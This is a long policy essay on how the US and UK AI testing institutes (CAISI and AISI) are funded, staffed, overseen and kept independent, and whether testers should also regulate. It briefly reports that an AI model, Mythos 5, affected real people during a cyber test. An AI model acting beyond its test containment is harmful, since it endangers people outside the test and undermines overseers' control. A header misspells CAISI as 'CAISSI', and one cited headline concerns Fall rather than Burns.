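The US Congress usually approves spending in two steps. An authorisation permits an agency to spend money on a purpose and often names an amount. An appropriation is a separate law that lets the agency draw the money from the Treasury, normally for one fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September.

Congress funded the US testing institute, then called CAISI, for fiscal 2026 through its parent body, NIST. In the statement accompanying the law, which Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes, Congress instructed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million through CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could give CAISI less without breaking the instruction. Congress passed the bill on 15 January 2026, three and a half months into the fiscal year and after a record-breaking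 government shutdown.

The bill H.R. 9363, which would write the institute into law, would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" for everything the bill asks the centre to do. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill's progress.

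The June discussion draft of a wider AI law included $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* says the draft appropriates this money, but a policy bill normally authorises spending and leaves the appropriations committees to provide the money.

| Law or proposal | Amount per year | Fiscal years | Total | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
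| 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | 2026 | $10 million | Enacted |
| House appropriations bill | Up to $15 million | 2027 | $15 million | Not enacted |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 2027–2032 | $120 million | Authorisation, not enacted |
| Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | 2027–2032 | $600 million | Authorisation, withdrawn |
| June discussion draft | $100 million | 2027–2029 | $300 million | Never introduced in that form |

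Only the first row is actual funding. Even if Congress passed H.R. 9363 with the full $120 million authorised, the appropriations committees could provide, for example, $5 million in the first year and nothing in the second. The bill's five-year limit is a smaller problem. If the bill became law in early 2027, the centre's legal basis would expire in early 2032, partway through the last year of authorised spending.

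An authorisation isn't strictly necessary either, since the institute has received an appropriation without a law of its own. Its value is mostly political, because it gives the institute's supporters an agreed figure to cite when the appropriations committees divide up the budget, and makes a much smaller sum look like a failure to carry out what Congress decided.

### The unfinished budget for 2027

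The House Appropriations Committee sent its *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) to the full House on 15 May. The committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) provides up to $15 million for CAISI, as much as 50% more than in 2026, but some of that has to pay for a grant programme on AI chip security and ways to verify the chips' location. If the grants took $5 million, CAISI would have no more for testing than it had in 2026.

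The House committee would also cut NIST's overall budget by 30%, or $547 million, to about $1.3 billion. CAISI relies on NIST for buildings, administration and colleagues in other laboratories. In the same report, the committee asks NIST for new AI guidance on several subjects, including a security framework within 180 days that would draw on CAISI's work. CAISI could therefore have a larger budget line but less support from NIST and more work to do.

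The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 12 November. Its first page labels it a draft for the committee's use "in preparation for markup", the meeting at which members amend and vote on a text. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields it wants NIST and two other science agencies to support. A summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but doesn't give a separate figure for the testing institute.

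Until the two chambers agree, a stopgap law keeps the government running. It expires on 11 December, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported on 19 November that negotiators still hadn't settled the amounts for 2027. Stopgap laws generally let agencies continue at about the previous year's rate. From 1 October to 11 December, that gives the testing institute at most

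$$\$10\text{m} \times \frac{72}{365} \approx \$2\text{m}$$

Agencies usually can't start new programmes on stopgap money, so even if the final budget were generous, the institute would have only part of the year to use it. A manager who wanted to hire ten more testers in October couldn't have known whether there would be money to pay them in January.

### Who can take the money back

Congress can refuse to renew an agency's appropriation, but the executive branch may also keep the agency from spending money Congress has already provided. One method is the "pocket rescission", in which the president asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress's time to consider the request runs out. Senator Patty Murray wanted limits on the practice, but the stopgap deal appropriators announced in August left them out, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding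 patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026).

The 2026 law gave agencies some protection against quieter changes. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies had to submit spending plans, get the appropriations committees' approval before moving money away from a listed programme, and give 45 days' notice of layoffs. These rules make it harder to dismantle an institute without Congress noticing. They are less useful to CAISI because its allowance is "up to $10 million", so an official who spent only $6 million could say there had been no cut. Stand Up for Science Foundation reports growing concern in Congress that science agencies are delaying, redirecting or failing to spend their funding, and says the Senate's drafts would strengthen reporting requirements in response.

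### Does Britain spend eight times as much?

According to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the American institute's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies about $80 million a year for AISI. The ratio is useful for comparing the two testing bodies, but the sums don't cover the same things. AISI's spending includes grants to outside researchers, while NIST does AI measurement work outside its testing institute. The full $55 million minimum for AI at NIST is more than two-thirds of the British figure. The fiscal years also differ, since Britain's begins in April.

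AISI's funding has also been planned further ahead. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI. When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it said it would maintain the 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. British spending reviews then set departments' budgets several years ahead, so managers can make multi-year plans that their American counterparts can't.

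None of this binds ministers much. Parliament approves spending every year, and a spending review fixes a department's total more firmly than the share of any unit inside it. A minister could take money from AISI to rescue another programme. The risk is higher than usual because Andy Burnham has abolished AISI's parent department, so the institute may have to defend its share to officials who didn't plan its budget. AISI is better funded than the American institute and probably more secure, but it depends on continued support from the Treasury and whichever department takes it over.

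### What $10 million buys

An institute spends its money mainly on specialists, computing power and secure facilities. The specialists design tests and interpret the results. They need computing power to run models, sometimes thousands of times, and secure rooms and networks if they handle unreleased models or classified information about weapons.

Invented but plausible figures show how quickly an institute could spend $10 million. If it employs 25 specialists at $280,000 a year each, including benefits and office costs, they cost $7 million. Secure facilities and equipment cost another $1.5 million, which leaves $1.5 million for running the tests.

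Suppose also that one attempt at a long cyber task costs $500 in computing. A test of 50 tasks, with ten attempts at each, on three versions of a model costs

$$50 \times 10 \times 3 \times \$500 = \$750{,}000$$

The institute could afford two such tests a year. It could run ten by cutting the attempts from ten to two, but it would be far more likely to miss an ability that a model shows only some of the time. It can do much more testing when developers let it use their models for free. That helps explain how CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and it also means that the companies pay for much of their own testing.

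With $100 million, the same institute could run long tests on every major release and keep enough people free to deal with an emergency, but only if it could hire the staff.

### Pay, departures and the cap on experts

Frontier developers can offer salaries and shares that no government would match. AISI has hired well anyway, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so pay isn't decisive. Researchers may accept lower pay in exchange for early access to many companies' models, public service, or a few years of experience that will be valuable later. These attractions work only while the institute has interesting models to test and seems likely to last.

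The American institute has had more trouble. ABC News reported in November that people had left and that it had no permanent leader, but didn't say how many had left or whether pay was the cause. Political upheaval is at least as likely a cause, and raising salaries wouldn't do much to keep people who leave for that reason.

H.R. 9363 would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. NIST can recruit these experts under a special authority that exempts it from some civil service rules. Roll Call reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it because the right number wasn't clear yet. A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would extend NIST's special hiring authority until 2035, according to a summary on congress.wiki.

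Some limit is defensible, since special hiring bypasses rules that protect against favouritism. But a fixed number is poorly suited to an uncertain budget. If the cap were 20 experts at $280,000 each, they would cost $5.6 million. If the budget then rose from $20 million to $100 million, the institute still couldn't hire a twenty-first expert through special hiring. It would have to spend the extra money on computing, contractors and staff hired through the slower ordinary process.

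### Charging the developers

Developers could easily afford to pay for the institutes. Four large technology companies expected to spend about $650 billion on capital projects in 2026, and $100 million is 0.015% of that. New York already plans to fund its new AI office from developers' fees. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American institute more money, though from the public budget.

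The institute's independence depends heavily on how it collects the money. If it charged for each test and testing stayed voluntary, a company that disliked a critical finding could skip the next test, and the institute would lose income as well as access. A compulsory levy based on revenue would protect that income, because a company would pay the same amount whether its model did well or badly, and whether or not it volunteered the model. But a levy needs a law, and neither AISI nor the American institute has one.

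Drug regulation shows that even compulsory fees can affect how a regulator works. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and fees now provide close to half of the agency's budget. Congress renews the system every five years, after the FDA has negotiated performance goals with the industry, such as deciding on most standard applications within ten months. The money let the FDA hire more reviewers, and patients got new drugs sooner.

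The deadlines may have compromised safety. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems afterward than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed the analysis. No single company could buy an approval, so if the finding is right, the danger came from the deadlines the industry obtained in exchange for its fees. An AI levy tied to a guaranteed testing time would create the same pressure to finish on time, particularly if a developer could release its model once the deadline passed, as in OpenAI's blueprint.

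Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, has more control over its income. It raises its budget from those firms, setting the fees itself after consulting them and charging larger businesses more. It keeps enough of the fines it collects to cover its enforcement costs and passes the rest to the Treasury, so it can't balance its budget by imposing more fines. The FCA doesn't have to ask ministers for money every year, which makes it hard for them to underfund it.

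A frontier AI levy would be less stable than the FCA's because so few companies would pay it. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms. If five developers shared the cost of an AI institute equally, the departure of one would remove a fifth of the budget, which would give each developer leverage over the institute. Britain would also have to collect most of the money from American companies. A reserve fund, or a law requiring the Treasury to cover a shortfall, would reduce this leverage.

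Charging fees doesn't automatically free a US agency from the yearly budget process either. The US Patent and Trademark Office is funded by its fees, but the House Appropriations Committee still has to make the $5.16 billion the office expects to collect in 2027 available for spending. Congress would have to exempt an AI levy from this step if it wanted the institute to keep working when budget talks fail.

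### Donated computing and philanthropy

A developer or cloud company could give an institute computing power, which is one of its largest costs. But the donor could stop at any time, and a company that hosts the tests may be able to see what the institute is testing for, which is a serious problem if the donor's own model is the next to be tested. AISI can use Britain's public supercomputers for some of its work, but no institute can avoid the problem entirely, because a closed model usually runs on machines owned by its developer or a cloud partner. An institute can at least pay the normal price, publish any discounts, and keep its private test questions away from companies that train models.

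Foundations can pay for work that governments neglect and can often decide faster. But their grants usually last a few years, and a donor with strong views on AI may influence which risks the institute studies. Critics could then dismiss an alarming result as the donor's opinion. Outside fellows raise a related concern, since a university or foundation often pays their salaries while they work in government. The Senate bill on NIST's hiring powers includes research-security rules for temporary fellows who aren't federal employees, according to congress.wiki.

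Company donations pose the least risk to an institute's independence when they fund something other than evaluating the donor. AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research, has had backing from Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, public bodies and charities. If Anthropic stopped contributing, some researchers would lose grants, but AISI could still test Anthropic's models. If Anthropic paid the testers' salaries instead, AISI would have to consider whether it could lose that money each time it found a problem with Claude.

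## Should the body that tests models also regulate them?

An institute's budget limits how many models it can test, and its legal position determines what happens when a test finds a problem. Most institutes can only warn the developer or the government. Three main proposals would change this.

### Four arrangements

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the bodies that test models to regulate them too. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written for Britain, proposes that AISI license frontier developers. A company would need a licence to train a model above 10^25 operations, and another company would need one to build products on that model. A board could order the shutdown of a dangerous system. Its American paper with the same title would move the US institute out of the Commerce Department and put it under commissioners from both parties.

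A second possibility is for the safety institute to advise a separate regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has moved towards this view. In *Safety first?* (2024), it called for laws letting both AISI and sector regulators obtain models and their training data, and block unsafe releases. By July 2026 it wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). AISI would presumably still supply much of the expertise.

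The institute could also supervise private verifiers, as CAISI would have done under the June draft of a US federal law. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal body to do a similar job. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers an industry-led body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, as 张 reported in the Chinese news article *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*.

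The institute could also remain a research body, as it would under H.R. 9363. Britain's AI minister defended voluntary testing in August 2026 without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

The differences are clearest in a case where testers find, ten days before a launch, that a model gives novices real help with making a dangerous virus.

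| Arrangement | Who finds the problem | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Institute is the regulator | The institute | It can block the release, and the developer can go to court |
| Institute advises a regulator | The institute | The regulator weighs the finding and decides |
| Institute supervises private verifiers | A private verifier | The verifier refuses to pass the model; whether that stops the launch depends on the law |
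| Institute does research only | The institute | It warns the developer and ministers, and the developer decides |

### Expertise and a single authority

The best argument for combining the roles is that the people who ran a test know what its results mean. Mythos Preview, for instance, finished AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. An official who read only that the model "completed the attack" or that it "usually failed" would probably misjudge the danger.

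A separate regulator could ask the testers to explain their results, but it would need staff who knew what to ask. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, told a House hearing that such people are especially hard to recruit, according to FedScoop. A regulator and a separate institute would compete for the same few candidates.

However, much of a regulator's work has little to do with testing. ControlAI would also license every data centre that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. About 100 modern AI chips can do that. Even running at full speed without a break, a data centre of that size would reach ControlAI's training threshold only after

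$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{17}} = 10^8 \text{ seconds} \approx 3.2 \text{ years}$$

AISI would therefore have to supervise many companies that could not realistically train a frontier model on their own. Its testing team might become a small department in a licensing office.

Expertise also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed five tests for a British AI bill, one of which concerned who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). A tester can estimate how much a model helps a novice, but whether the model's benefits justify that risk is a political judgment, and voters have no particular reason to leave it to computer scientists.

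Developers might still like a combined body because they would have only one authority to satisfy. A company that passed its test would know how the regulator viewed its model. With two bodies, the company could pass the institute's test and then lose its case before the regulator.

This advantage is real for catastrophic risks but smaller for other risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to dozens of people who work on evaluations and concluded that safety depends on the product and its setting as well as the model. A model that passes every test on weapons and hacking could still give dangerous advice when a hospital uses it to decide which patients to see first. A health regulator would have to judge that tool, so the companies involved would answer to more than one authority anyway.

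### Would companies still be candid?

Opponents of combining the roles expect companies to share less with a body that can punish them. Take a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue that could lend testers a version of its model without safeguards, although no law requires this. It expects to save $20 million by finding flaws early. If the testers can fine it 3% of revenue, and it sees a 5% chance that their findings will lead to such a fine, the expected cost is

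$$0.05 \times 0.03 \times \$20\text{bn} = \$30\text{m}$$

so it keeps that version to itself. These figures are invented, but aviation offers real evidence of the same problem. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, began inviting pilots to report hazards and their own mistakes. Pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA took over the reports the following year. The FAA agreed not to use them for enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. NASA has since collected well over a million reports.

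Anonymity would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. NASA removes names from pilots' reports, and one pilot is hard to identify among hundreds of thousands. A regulator could easily guess which of half a dozen frontier developers had sent an anonymous report.

Developers' voluntary cooperation has also been unreliable. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the pre-release access it requested. Access later improved without a new law, which somewhat weakens the case for making it compulsory, but AISI still lost access for a time in 2026.

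H.R. 9363 would ban regulators from using information that companies volunteer. That may work for minor problems but not for the virus finding in the table.

### Courts and crash investigators

Enforcement also brings litigation. If an institute blocks a release, the developer's lawyers will want the test records, the drafts and the emails in which researchers expressed doubts. Researchers who expect this may write less down and publish later.

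Putting the testers in a separate body from the regulator helps only partly, because a regulator that relies on a test has to defend it in court no matter who ran it. Legal protection for the testers' research may help more. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but can't fine anyone. Parties to a lawsuit for damages can't use the board's accident reports as evidence, although they can use the factual records its investigators compile. An AI law could similarly let courts see test scores but exclude the AI safety institute's opinion of who was at fault.

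The NTSB doesn't regulate airlines, but it has subpoena powers, so an airline can't refuse to cooperate. An AI safety institute could similarly have legal access without becoming a regulator. This weakens the common assumption in the AI debate that a testing body must choose between having legal access and not punishing companies.

Separating the two roles can delay action, though. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in July 1996, killing 230 people, the NTSB recommended that December that airliners reduce the flammable vapour in their tanks. The FAA didn't issue a final rule requiring this until 2008. An AI model might be obsolete within a year of an institute's warning.

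Crash investigators also have an easier job in one respect, because everyone agrees that the plane crashed. An institute testing an unreleased model usually has to predict harm that hasn't happened, which gives the company much more room to dispute the findings.

### Marking its own tests

A regulator that designs a test, runs it and punishes companies based on the result has a reason to defend a bad test. UK AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had affected real people during a cyber test, and in October it published an update on its security changes and the work that remained. If AISI had also been the regulator responsible for keeping models contained, it would have had to investigate itself.

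A regulator may also be slow to accept bad news about a product it has approved. The US Institute of Medicine found a related weakness at the Food and Drug Administration in 2006, after Merck had withdrawn the painkiller Vioxx. The staff who approved drugs had more authority than the staff who monitored their safety afterward.

Outside review can reduce both problems. Courts can overturn a decision, and outside experts, such as those on the EU's scientific panel, could repeat a test. But the experts would also need access to the model, and a judge is unlikely to notice that an evaluation gave a model too few attempts.

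### What nuclear regulators separated

People who want to split AI bodies by function often cite nuclear power. Until 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear energy and regulated its safety. Congress then gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator.

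Until after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary investigation blamed the disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. In 2012 Japan set up a more independent regulator, which in 2024 refused for the first time to let a reactor restart.

These governments separated promotion from regulation, but they kept technical expertise inside the regulator or moved it there. The law that created the American regulator gave it its own research office. Japan merged a separate organisation of nuclear safety experts into its regulator in 2014. France made a similar merger in 2025, over the objections of many of the experts, who feared that the public could no longer tell their advice from the regulator's decision.

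Nuclear history therefore gives good reason not to put the US institute in charge of enforcing safety while it also has orders to secure American dominance in AI standards, but little reason to oppose a regulator having its own laboratory.

A different reason to keep AI testers separate from the regulator for now is that they still revise their methods every few months and do much of their best work on models that companies lend them. Nuclear engineers had well-established methods by the time of the Japanese and French mergers, and the law required operators to let inspectors in. A testing body with a legal right of access, and a separate regulator that enforces that right and makes the decisions, would protect the science better than a merger. However, a country with only a dozen capable testers might reasonably decide that it has too few to staff two bodies.

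### CAISSI's leaders, publications and supervisors

A separate testing body still needs protection from the politicians above it. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, became director of the American institute in April 2026 and lost the job after four days, according to a letter from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China.

Accounts of the reason differ. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which the administration was then in conflict with. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department chose somebody else while Burns was still being hired. The two accounts are compatible, since the second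 doesn't explain why the department changed its mind.

His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November there still wasn't one, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was doing both jobs.

The institute had also lost much of its freedom to publish. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction followed concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but hardly a reason to withhold a general finding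 that a model is better at hacking than the last one.

The halt seems to have been partial. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), published in August by the House Select Committee on the CCP, says the institute had stopped publishing information on content manipulation by Chinese models, which suggests it was still publishing other findings. Republicans objected too. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, asks the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible" and argues that its findings on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them.

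The White House's role in running the institute went beyond the halt. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the institute. The White House also planned to bring in three of its senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to the report.

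Cairncross was one of the officials who ordered the halt, according to Gizmodo. His office also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and later asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI. One official can therefore press a company to hold back a model, supervise the people who test it and help decide whether the public sees their results. If the tests didn't support the request, outsiders would probably never find out. Nobody has shown that officials altered a finding, but so little has been published that it would be hard to rule out.

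### Does closeness to the president help?

Some people think the institute will gain from the new arrangement because being closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, ABC News reports. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI policy.

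This argument has some merit. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate information about software vulnerabilities, and the institute wasn't on the official list of participating agencies, according to 张. The institute's independence is of little use if nobody consults it. Kratsios has also told Congress that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources", and an official who helps to run it has more reason to fight for its budget.

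The office is less likely to gain money than influence, because Congress decides the budget and can be suspicious of an office that stops sharing its work. But influence depends on officials wanting to hear the findings, and a new president could bring in advisers who don't.

ControlAI proposes commissioners with staggered terms, so that one president can't replace them all at once. This may no longer offer much protection. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

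Congress could protect the institute's evaluations instead of its director's job. It could require the institute to publish a short summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days, with sensitive details in a classified annex, and to send the full results to committees led by both parties. A president could still appoint a loyal director, but hiding a result would be harder.

### Independence from the companies

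Testers also depend on developers for access to models, so an institute that needs a company's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. AISI doesn't always do so. In September 2026 it published unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra while the White House's request was still keeping new American models from it. But outsiders can't see the criticisms an institute leaves out.

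Staff also move between AI companies and the institutes that test their models. UK AISI advertises that its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind. Barring such hires would exclude many people who know how companies build frontier models. A more practical rule would keep new staff away from tests of their former employer's models for a year or two, make them sell their shares, and delay their return to industry. The rule should apply equally to every company and be in place before anyone is hired. Otherwise officials can use a tester's past as a pretext, which Burns's supporters suspect happened.

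### Private verifiers and the Boeing precedent

If government testers are scarce and exposed to political pressure, private verifiers look attractive. They can pay market salaries, specialise in narrow subjects such as biosecurity, and grow faster than a public agency. A new president doesn't replace their managers. Several competing firms might also find better testing methods than one institute would.

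A verifier may try to please whoever pays it. The US government has long let aircraft makers' employees do part of the FAA's certification work. Boeing's staff did much of this work for the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An international review found that the FAA hadn't known enough about the software to assess it properly. Congressional investigators also found a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did this work for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure.

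An AI verifier would be a separate company whose staff wouldn't answer to the developer's managers, so the danger would be smaller in that respect than in the Boeing case. But verifiers would be harder to supervise, because the FAA could check Boeing's work against decades of detailed engineering standards, and a government would have very few for AI. It would need its own testers to repeat a sample of evaluations, so private verification reduces the need for a public institute but doesn't remove it. ARI's plan accounts for this problem by having government examiners do the checking first and private ones join later.

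Letting developers choose their verifier creates a further problem. Imagine that four verifiers exist and that each would mistakenly pass a certain dangerous model with a probability of 20%. If their errors are independent and the developer can sound them all out before hiring one, the chance that it finds one willing to pass the model is

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%$$

If somebody else picks the verifier at random, the chance is 20%.

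### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would still pay, but they couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work. The Federation is right that in most cases no neutral party chooses the auditor, but it overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rely "entirely" on companies and the vendors they select, since AISI and CAISI also test models.

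The best evidence for this design comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories were randomly assigned an auditor instead. These auditors were paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

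An inspector can check an auditor's measurement of chimney smoke by measuring it again, but when two honest AI auditors disagree about a model's risk, a second test can't always show which of them was wrong. Assigning auditors at random would stop companies from choosing lenient ones, but the clearinghouse would also need agreed methods before it could catch careless ones.

The proposal's main weakness is that its fee is opt-in, so the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join. Congress could fix this by requiring neutral assignment of auditors for any audit that federal law mandates. The FRONTIER Act would already require large developers to hire an auditor every year, so they would lose only the right to choose which one.
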